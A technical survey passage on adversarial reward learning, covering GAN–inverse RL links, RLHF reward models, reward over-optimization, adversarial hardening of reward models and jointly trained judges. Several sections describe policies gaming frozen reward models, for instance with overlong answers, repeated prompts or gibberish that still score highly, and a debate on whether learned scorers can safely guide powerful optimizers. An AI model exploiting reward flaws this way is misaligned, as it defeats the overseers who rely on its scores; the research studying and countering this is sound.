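Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to build a discriminator that retains a reward. They started from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$, a whole sequence of states and actions, with probability

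$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z}.$$

The expert usually behaves well but sometimes makes mistakes, and the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward lost. $Z$ is the sum of $\exp R$ over all possible trajectories, which is as hard to compute as the sum in a Boltzmann machine.

If the policy produces $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$, the optimal discriminator is $p/(p+q)$. An image generator usually can't compute $q$, but a policy assigns a probability to each action, so $q$ is available. The discriminator then only has to learn the expert's part:

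$$D(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)/Z}{\exp R(\tau)/Z + q(\tau)}$$

Here $R$ is a neural network and $Z$ is a trainable number, and both learn from the usual discriminator loss. Dividing $D$ by $1-D$ and taking the logarithm gives the logit, $R(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$. The reward is therefore

$$R(\tau) = \log\frac{D(\tau)}{1-D(\tau)} + \log q(\tau) + \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't affect which ones score higher.

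Finn and colleagues proved that training this GAN is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing method for inverse reinforcement learning. The proof has three parts:

- **The constant.** Let $\tilde\mu = \tfrac12(\exp R/Z + q)$ be the model's estimate of the even mixture of expert and policy trajectories. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to $Z$ to zero gives $Z = \mathbb{E}[\exp R(\tau)/\tilde\mu(\tau)]$, averaged over that mixture. This is importance sampling, which estimates a huge sum from a sample by dividing each term by the probability of drawing it.
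- **The reward.** With this $Z$, the gradient for $R$ is the same as in maximum likelihood. It raises the reward of the expert's trajectories and lowers the reward of those that the current $R$ makes likely.
- **The policy.** Suppose the policy minimises the sum of the minimax and non-saturating losses, $\log(1-D) - \log D$. This is minus the logit, so its average is $\log Z - \mathbb{E}_q[R(\tau)] - H(q)$. The policy therefore maximises its reward plus its entropy.

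The policy's loss is also $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_R)$, where $p_R$ is the distribution that $R$ implies. This reverse KL divergence penalises the policy only lightly for omitting behaviours that $p_R$ includes. Finn and colleagues consider that an advantage when a policy is too simple to reproduce everything the expert does, because a few realistic behaviours are better than a blend of many.

A small example shows the difference between this reward and the discriminator's score. Suppose there are only two trajectories, and the expert chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. With optimal discriminators, three different policies give these values:

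| Policy's probabilities of A and B | $D(A)$ | $D(B)$ | $R(A) - R(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.667 | 1.386 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.386 |

The discriminator first scores A higher, then B, and finally scores them equally. The reward is always $\log 4$ higher for A than for B, because adding $\log q$ cancels the policy's influence.

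But $R$ is a reward only if the assumption about the expert is correct. Otherwise $R$ is the logarithm of how often the expert does something, plus a constant. A pointless habit would then get a high reward, and an excellent move the expert never thought of would get a low one. The cancellation also requires an accurate discriminator, and the discriminator learns little about trajectories that neither the expert nor the policy produces.

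### Rewards that survive a change of environment

Finn and colleagues presented only the theory. When Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried the method, it failed on all but the simplest of four standard tasks, because a discriminator that judges whole trajectories easily overfits. Their own method, AIRL, judges single steps instead:

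$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

At equilibrium, $D$ is one half, so $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Under the maximum entropy assumption, this equals the expert's advantage function, which measures how good an action is compared with the overall value of the state. So the structured discriminator still ranks actions after training, but its ranking applies to the environment in which the expert acted. If the expert always turned left to get around a wall, $f$ rewards turning left even after someone has moved the wall.

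Behaviour alone can't show which states are rewarded as goals and which as steps towards them, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts each later step. These additions, called reward shaping, cancel over a whole run, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. If the learned reward attaches them to actions, they stop cancelling once the same actions lead to different states.

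AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The network $h$ can account for the shaping, which leaves $g$ to represent the reward. Because $g$ depends only on the state, it can reward reaching the goal but not an action such as turning left.

Fu and colleagues tested this by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a maze with a moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl on the hind legs and scored 130, against 316 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL has no reward to retrain on, so they transferred its policy directly, and it scored −59.

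When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. Restricting $g$ to the state can also lower performance, as it did on HalfCheetah, where AIRL's score fell from 1,840 to 892.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), $g$ is guaranteed to equal the true reward, up to a constant, only if the true reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, the equilibrium is exact, and the states are sufficiently connected. The note also points out that the advantage function contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities. On this view, the discriminator's contribution is to split the advantage into reward and shaping.

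In *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020) used this close relation between the discriminator and the expert's policy by replacing $\exp f$ with the action probabilities of a second policy, $\tilde\pi$. The discriminator is then optimal when $\tilde\pi$ matches the expert, so training the discriminator also produces the next policy, with no reinforcement learning. They report results that match or beat those of standard methods. This works because imitation requires only the expert's action probabilities. A separate reward is useful when the environment or the learner changes.

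Robotics researchers still use unstructured discriminators widely. Adversarial Motion Priors, for example, rewards a robot for moving like recorded humans or animals, while a second reward defines its task. *FMP* (2026) notes that such a discriminator trains together with one policy, so every new policy needs a new discriminator and access to all the recordings. As an alternative, it describes training a generative model on the recordings in advance, freezing it and deriving the reward from it. This model represents the data independently of the current policy, so it can train many policies. Reward models trained on human preferences can also stay fixed. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the adversarial approach to language models.

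### GANs as actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning already used two networks that train each other. The actor is the policy, and the critic learns to predict the total future reward of an action. (The critic in a Wasserstein GAN is a discriminator and does not predict reward.) When actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the actor can follow the gradient of the critic's prediction, much as a generator follows the gradient of the discriminator's output.

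*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes an environment in which GANs and actor-critic methods are almost the same. The actor's action is an image. The environment randomly shows the critic either this image or a real one, and the reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. The critic becomes a discriminator by learning to predict the reward. The actor must not have access to the real image, because it could copy it, and the actor updates only when the environment has shown the actor's image. Schmidhuber's derivation of GANs from artificial curiosity uses a similar environment, except that an exact copy of a training image earns 1.

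In this environment, however, the actor can't affect the reward, because chance alone decides whether the critic sees a real image. Every policy has an expected reward of one half, so the true policy gradient is always zero. The critic learns only that certain features correlate with reward. When the actor adds those features to its images, the reward doesn't rise, and the critic stops associating them with reward. Pfau and Vinyals attribute the conflict in a GAN to the actor's inability to affect the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the actor can earn more reward, and a more accurate critic helps it do so.

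Both methods are hard to train, so Pfau and Vinyals compared the techniques that researchers in each field used to stabilise them. This was the position in 2016:

| Technique | What it does | Shown to help GANs | Shown to help actor-critic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Pauses a network that gets too far ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalization | Rescales values inside a network | Yes | Yes |
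| Label smoothing | Replaces targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme ones | Yes | Not yet |
| Historical averaging | Penalises parameters for moving far from their past average | Yes | Not yet |
| Minibatch discrimination | Judges several samples together | Yes | Not yet |
| Replay buffer | Keeps old samples for further training | Not yet | Yes |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards varied actions | Not yet | Yes |
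| Compatible critic | Restricts the critic so that the policy gradient is unbiased | Not yet | Yes |
| Target network | Holds a network fixed while computing the critic's targets | Not applicable | Yes |

The most promising techniques to exchange were those that increase variety. An actor that explores too little resembles a generator that has collapsed, so Pfau and Vinyals suggested that minibatch discrimination might encourage exploration and that exploration methods might make generators more varied. Target networks don't carry over to GANs. They are useful because a critic's training target includes its own prediction for the next state, and a GAN has no next state. An unbiased policy gradient would also be useless to a GAN, since the true gradient is zero.

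Pfau and Vinyals tried a replay buffer, training the discriminator on old generated images as well as new ones. The generator failed to learn even simple distributions. This is likely because the discriminator then compares the real data with an average of past generators, so the current generator has to overcorrect for their errors. Old samples seem to cause less trouble in imitation learning. *ADP* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots to walk, trains its discriminator on stored movements. With the structured discriminator of Finn and colleagues, one can correct for the samples' age by calculating $q(\tau)$ as an average over all the policies that produced them.

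## Fixed reward models, and adversaries used to harden them

A discriminator learns its reward from demonstrations, but sometimes nobody can give good ones. Few people could write an excellent summary of a technical report, yet many could tell which of two summaries is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains language models on such comparisons. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a separate branch of reward learning from the methods that start from demonstrations. The usual procedure has four steps:

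1. Train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Generate two answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which is better.
3. Train a reward model to predict these choices.
4. Freeze the reward model, and train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward from it.

### From comparisons to a policy

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If $y_w$ is the answer that a person chose and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss is

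$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A score difference of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. R3GAN's discriminator minimises the same formula, with a real image in place of the preferred answer and a generated image in place of the rejected one.

The reward model has only seen answers much like those of the reference policy, and its scores are less reliable elsewhere. Step 4 therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from that policy:

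$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, derive the policy that maximises this kind of objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the distribution from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, $\exp R / Z$, with a starting distribution and an adjustable $\beta$ added.

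### Differences from a GAN

| | GAN | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels mean | Real or generated | Better or worse |
| The scorer during the other network's training | Keeps learning | Stays fixed |
| Score of an output that becomes too common | Falls | Stays the same |
| Ideal result | The distribution of the data | The reference policy, tilted towards high reward |

The most important difference between a discriminator and a reward model is in their labels. A discriminator at equilibrium gives every sample the same score, but a perfect reward model still ranks a good answer above a bad one however skilled the policy becomes, so it can remain useful after training. It also lets a policy produce better answers than the people who wrote the original ones, whereas a generator that improved on its data would count as having failed to match it.

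Because the reward model is fixed, step 4 is an ordinary optimisation problem with a single objective, without the cycling that can occur when two networks train against each other. But nothing corrects the reward model's mistakes either. If a GAN's generator finds a pattern that fools the discriminator, the discriminator's next updates lower that pattern's score, whereas a policy that finds such a pattern in a frozen reward model can use it in every answer.

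Whether the policy matches a distribution or concentrates on the highest-scoring output depends on $\beta$. In the earlier example, images A and B each make up half of the data, so a GAN's ideal generator produces them equally often. If people prefer B in 73% of comparisons, a score difference of 1, and the reference policy produces both equally often, then the best policy with $\beta = 1$ produces B 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 88%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.99%.

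### Over-optimization

If the policy trains for too long against a frozen reward model, its answers get worse while its scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

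They did so in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

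The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit, as were proxies trained on more comparisons, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty helped no more than stopping early did. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

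Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero with the same variance. Answers with a proxy score of 2 then have an average true score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average true score of 2. Half of the gain in proxy score is noise, but the average true score keeps rising with it. For the average true score to fall, the proxy's errors must be larger or more systematic among the answers it scores highest.

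Over-optimization doesn't require a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Direct alignment methods substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the $\beta \log Z$ term cancels, so they train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. Correcting for answer length, a feature that policies often exploit, did not solve the problem. Training on a limited set of comparisons is apparently enough to cause over-optimization.

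Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

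$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ explains why the gold score at first grows with the square root of the divergence. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplying the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a divergence of $K = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The part with $M$ applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean.

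To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. Under this rule, a thousandfold increase in comparisons, from 300 to 300,000, raises the attainable gain by less than half. The permitted divergence should grow in proportion to $\log M$, so it would slightly more than double over the same range. The rule levels off where the measured curves turn down, because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons and not what happens when a policy keeps exploiting a flawed proxy.

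### Loss of variety

A fixed reward also makes a policy less varied, even if the reward model has no errors. In the example with A and B, 27% of people's choices went to A. If that split reflects different tastes, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy almost never produces the image those people prefer. A discriminator would raise A's score as it became rare, but a frozen reward model gives an output the same score however often the policy produces it.

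Only the KL penalty counteracts this, and only weakly, because it is a reverse KL divergence, which penalises omissions lightly. A policy that keeps just the best 1% of what the reference policy would produce, in the same proportions, has a divergence of only 4.6. Experiments on over-optimization routinely go beyond that, since best-of-1,000 sampling has a divergence of about 5.9.

Training on a sum with one right answer is meant to eliminate the other answers, but the same narrowing can be a real loss for a poem or a list of research ideas. Unlike a collapsed GAN, the policy won't switch from one favoured output to another, because a fixed reward model never lowers the favoured output's score.

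### Do GAN-made faces show that AI can learn human values?

Some writers on AI risk have used GANs as evidence about whether a learned scorer can safely guide a powerful system. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because a system that learned all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that one could call faces fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks human. Yet the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com, which shows StyleGAN's output, almost never have such faults. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a network trained on many photographs is unlikely to. Grace thought that if AI learned human values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than the people who hold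 them.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that these networks have clearly learned what a face is, but that of all possible images, the one such a network scores as most face-like does not look human. Soares considered that image the relevant test because a system that pursues a goal searches for whatever scores highest.

Others objected that face generators draw samples and don't search for a maximum. Even a generator's most typical output, which StyleGAN2 produces when all the random inputs are set to zero, is an ordinary face. Soares's defenders answered that people want more than typical output from a planner, just as someone who asks for an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one. A system that searches for excellent outputs needs a scorer that remains accurate on the outputs the search finds.

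One participant predicted that a GAN's images would turn strange if the generator kept training after the discriminator had stopped. Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing experiment had already shown this in 2020, so Soares was right about frozen discriminators. But a discriminator is a poor example of a network that has learned what faces look like, because it is only trained to separate real images from the current generator's, so the experiment doesn't rule out a more robust scorer.

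In the formula for $\pi^*$, $\beta$ sets where the policy falls between sampling and maximising. With a large $\beta$ the policy samples from what it has learned, as Grace's generator does, and with a small $\beta$ it maximises the score, as Soares feared. Sampling is safer, but it mostly produces the kinds of plans that people already make. The more a developer wants results that nobody has achieved before, the further the policy has to move towards maximising.

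Continuing to train the scorer, as a GAN does, would help only if someone could supply correct labels. Anybody can label faces, since people recognise a bad one at a glance, and a mistake does no harm. People are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well, so a scorer trained on their judgments would learn what looks good to them. This seems the most serious weakness in Grace's analogy. The faces are good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything obvious, but they come from a task in which people can check every result.

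### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before a policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to produce bad answers with high scores, and then used these answers to correct the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$ that should make different mistakes. It works as follows:

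1. Start the adversary as a copy of an ordinary language model, and train it by reinforcement learning. If $R_1$ scores an answer above the ordinary model's average for that prompt, the adversary's reward is $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, with $\lambda$ around 10. Otherwise its reward is much lower.
2. Keep the answers that pass this threshold and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
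3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer that $R_1$ scores above average. Label the ordinary answer as better.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Repeat until the attack stops working, which took two rounds.

No person checks the labels in step 3, which rest on the assumption that an answer is bad if one reward model scores it highly and another scores it very low. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold model. Disagreement between the reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one for the adversary's answers (−0.70). This also suggests why an older remedy, penalising disagreement throughout RLHF, works less well, since most of the time the penalty adds noise.

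Human judges then confirmed that the attacks worked on three leading reward models. An attack counted as a success if the reward model scored the adversary's answer above another answer that the judges preferred. The table gives success rates in percent, from 50 examples per method:

| Reward model | Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary over-optimization | Adv-RM | Example of a flaw that Adv-RM found |
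|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20 | 20 | 100 | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13 | 24 | 83 | High scores despite gibberish in mid-text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18 | 18 | 79 | High scores for text without punctuation |

Human judges counted 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successes, but the language model Llama 405B counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may also fool language models used as judges.

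Policies trained on the hardened reward models improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that developers could be less precise about when to stop training. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

In Adv-RM, unlike in a GAN, the adversary is not the model that developers want to keep, so its answers can be bad as long as the reward model can learn from them. Each new reward model also trains on the examples from all rounds, which should keep old flaws from coming back. But the adversary's answers lack variety. Adding many more than 1,000 of them made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on similar examples. The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly. The attack's failure after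 two rounds therefore shows that the new reward model resists this adversary, but a policy might still find other flaws.

### An adversary with checkable errors

In mathematics, rules can supply the labels. Juneja and colleagues worked with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Labeling the steps by hand is expensive. Cheaper methods infer the labels from whether the final answer is right, so they mark faulty steps as correct when those steps happen to lead to the right answer.

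In their method, APRM, a generator takes a correct step from a textbook-style solution and tries to corrupt it so that the reward model won't notice. A program compares the altered step with the original and decides whether it is still correct. The players then receive these rewards:

| Altered step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
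| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The program first checks that the altered step resembles the original in length, wording and meaning. It then looks for errors by comparing the two steps algebraically and numerically and by checking units, illegal operations such as division by zero, and the conditions of any theorem used. The program labels an altered step as correct if it is still correct, whereas a GAN would label every altered step as fake because it came from the generator. The reward model therefore learns to recognize errors rather than the generator's style. But the program needs a correct solution for comparison, which limits training to problems that somebody has already solved.

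The generator's errors became subtler with training. One problem involved a die whose faces change after the first roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the probability for each of two cases but gave them equal weight when averaging, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

Juneja and colleagues borrowed several techniques from GAN research. Both 8-billion-parameter networks used optimistic updates to avoid circling. Without these updates, the accuracy of a model guided by APRM fell from 85.2% to 79.2%. Half of the steps used to train the reward model were correct, and the rest came from current and past generators so that it wouldn't forget old errors. Old samples do less harm here than in Pfau and Vinyals's GAN, because a wrong step remains wrong whichever generator produced it.

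The theory is less convincing. Juneja and colleagues prove that training converges quickly, but their proof is about probabilities over answers, not the networks' parameters, and they don't claim to reach the equilibrium in practice. They also assume that the whole game is well behaved if each player's own objective is, which may not be true when the players' rewards don't sum to zero. They state another theorem that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, on the grounds that every answer keeps a probability above zero. In the example with A and B, A still has a probability of about 0.005% at $\beta = 0.1$, which satisfies the theorem but would count as collapse in practice.

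To test APRM, four language models attempted each step of a problem up to five times under its guidance. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier process reward model in the comparison, but a plain average of the published scores on five mathematics benchmarks gives about 2.3 points. APRM was slightly worse on average on MATH500, which resembles the training problems most closely, and gained about 5 points on the harder OlympiadBench. This pattern fits the idea that adversarial examples mainly help with unfamiliar errors.

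APRM did better as a training signal. Juneja and colleagues trained the language model Gemma-3-12B separately with three rewards. Its score on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers alone, to 83.0% with ReST-MCTS, and to 86.8% with APRM. On JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data, the scores were 48.2%, 51.6% and 58.6%, in the same order.

APRM still approved solutions that used a theorem where its conditions didn't hold. One applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. The labelling program was supposed to catch such errors, but Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced them, perhaps because it was too small. In a separate test, enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the reward model.

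## Training a language model and its judge together

Adv-RM makes a reward model more robust before a policy trains on it. Developers can instead keep training the reward model alongside the policy, as a GAN trains its discriminator alongside its generator. The reward model, usually a language model called a judge, learns to distinguish the policy's latest answers from a set of good ones, and the policy earns reward for answers that the judge classifies as coming from that set. Researchers tried this on text soon after GANs appeared, with little success, and returned to it in 2025.

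### Why early text GANs disappointed

Words are discrete, so gradients cannot pass from the discriminator back through a text generator's random choice of words. SeqGAN, which Lantao Yu and colleagues published in 2017, got around this by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as its reward, much as GAIL does with a robot's movements.

These rewards were sparse because SeqGAN's discriminator scored only complete sequences, giving a twenty-word sentence a single score. SeqGAN estimated the value of an unfinished sentence by completing it several times and averaging the scores, which was slow and noisy. The small generators of the time also wrote poorly, so a decent discriminator could reject almost everything and give it all nearly the same reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) remark in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI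 Music Interaction* that adversarial methods mostly fell out of favour once large language models arrived.

Those same language models make the approach more promising now. They write fluently before adversarial training begins, and a copy of one makes a knowledgeable judge. Most of the recent methods also use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a group of answers to each prompt. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the algorithm gives answer $i$ the advantage

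$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The reward is still one number per answer, but comparing answers to the same prompt removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others.

### Imitating a teacher or an expert

The recent methods differ mainly in which text they use as the "real" data. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the output of a stronger model. Its method, GAD, trains a small "student" model to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, whose answers OpenAI sells but whose internal probabilities it keeps private. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss from RLHF to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student's reward is the score the discriminator gives its answer.

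Ye and colleagues also trained a discriminator on the output of a fixed student, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the teacher's answers averaged about 330. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

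GPT-4o scored the answers, giving the largest student an average of 52.1, compared with 51.7 for the teacher and 50.6 for a student that had only learned to predict the teacher's text. GAD's answers were about a third longer than the teacher's, which may have raised their scores, but human evaluators also preferred GAD to plain imitation. As in image GANs, the balance between the two networks mattered. Both had a warm-up phase, and without the discriminator's warm-up, a mid-sized student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the score for plain imitation.

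*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses expert answers instead of a teacher model's. In its method, RARO, a single language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers a question. The critic reads that answer alongside the expert's, reasons about them, and either says which one is the expert's or declares a tie.

At the equilibrium, where the policy matches the expert, a critic that must pick one answer can only guess. Equally good answers then get rewards of 0 or 1 at random, and the policy trains on noise. RARO addresses this by letting the critic declare a tie. The critic's reward is 1 for finding the expert's answer, 0 for a mistake and, in one setting, 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has a higher expected reward than picking an answer unless the critic is more than 55% sure. If every answer in a group ties, all the rewards are equal and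 GRPO does not change the policy.

On an arithmetic puzzle, a model trained with RARO solved 54.4% of problems, close to the 57.7% solved by a model trained with a verifiable reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the expert's answers word by word, reached 40.7%. The gap between RARO and the verifiable reward was wider on harder mathematics, where a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with the verifiable reward. Poetry has no exact check, so GPT-5 compared the models' poems with the expert's. It chose the RARO model's poems 25% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 5.9% of the time.

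Several of RARO's parts come from GAN practice. On the mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 41.3%. It scored 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time, and 35.4% without a replay buffer of old answers, which keeps the critic from forgetting earlier tricks. The critic was also useful after training. Using it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each problem raised the smallest model's accuracy to 53.6%. A GAN's discriminator could not pick out better answers at the ideal equilibrium, because it would give every sample the same score, but RARO's policy was still well short of the expert.

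R-AIRL, the method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses experts' written reasoning as well as their answers. It labels reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer as good, even if the policy wrote it, rather than labelling everything the policy writes as fake. It labels expert reasoning with a deliberately inserted error as bad. Adding the answer check raised the share of a set of school mathematics problems that a model with 3 billion parameters solved from 31% to 56%. The paper describes the method as free of external verifiers, but verifiable rewards in mathematics also work by comparing a final answer with a known one. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from information about correctness, not from imitation.

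R-AIRL also tested scoring every token, the obvious remedy for sparse rewards. On the same kind of problem, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% accuracy when the critic scored only the end of the reasoning and 38.4% when the critic scored each token. Scoring every token gives the critic many more chances to be wrong, and in some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

### Adding a judge to another reward

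When an exact check covers only part of what people want, a judge can assess the rest. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained models to repair faulty programs. Models trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. In their method, VARL, the reward is the test result (0 or 1) multiplied by the discriminator's probability $D$ that a person wrote the repair.

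The policy's average reward is then its pass rate times the average of $D$ over its correct answers. If the discriminator is optimal, and $p_g$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of the policy's correct answers and of the reference answers, the second factor is

$$\sum_y p_g(y)\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)+p_g(y)} = \frac12 - \frac14 \sum_y \frac{(p_{\text{ref}}(y)-p_g(y))^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)+p_g(y)}.$$

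The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero only when the distributions match. In the earlier example, where the data contain A and B equally often and the generator produces A with probability 0.9, the average of $D$ is 0.405, compared with 0.5 for a perfect match. The logit would be a worse reward. It is negative whenever $D$ is below one half, so the policy would lose reward by passing the check. It is also unbounded, which makes the policy gradient noisy.

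VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training with a discriminator but without the check also kept the edits small, but it did not improve accuracy.

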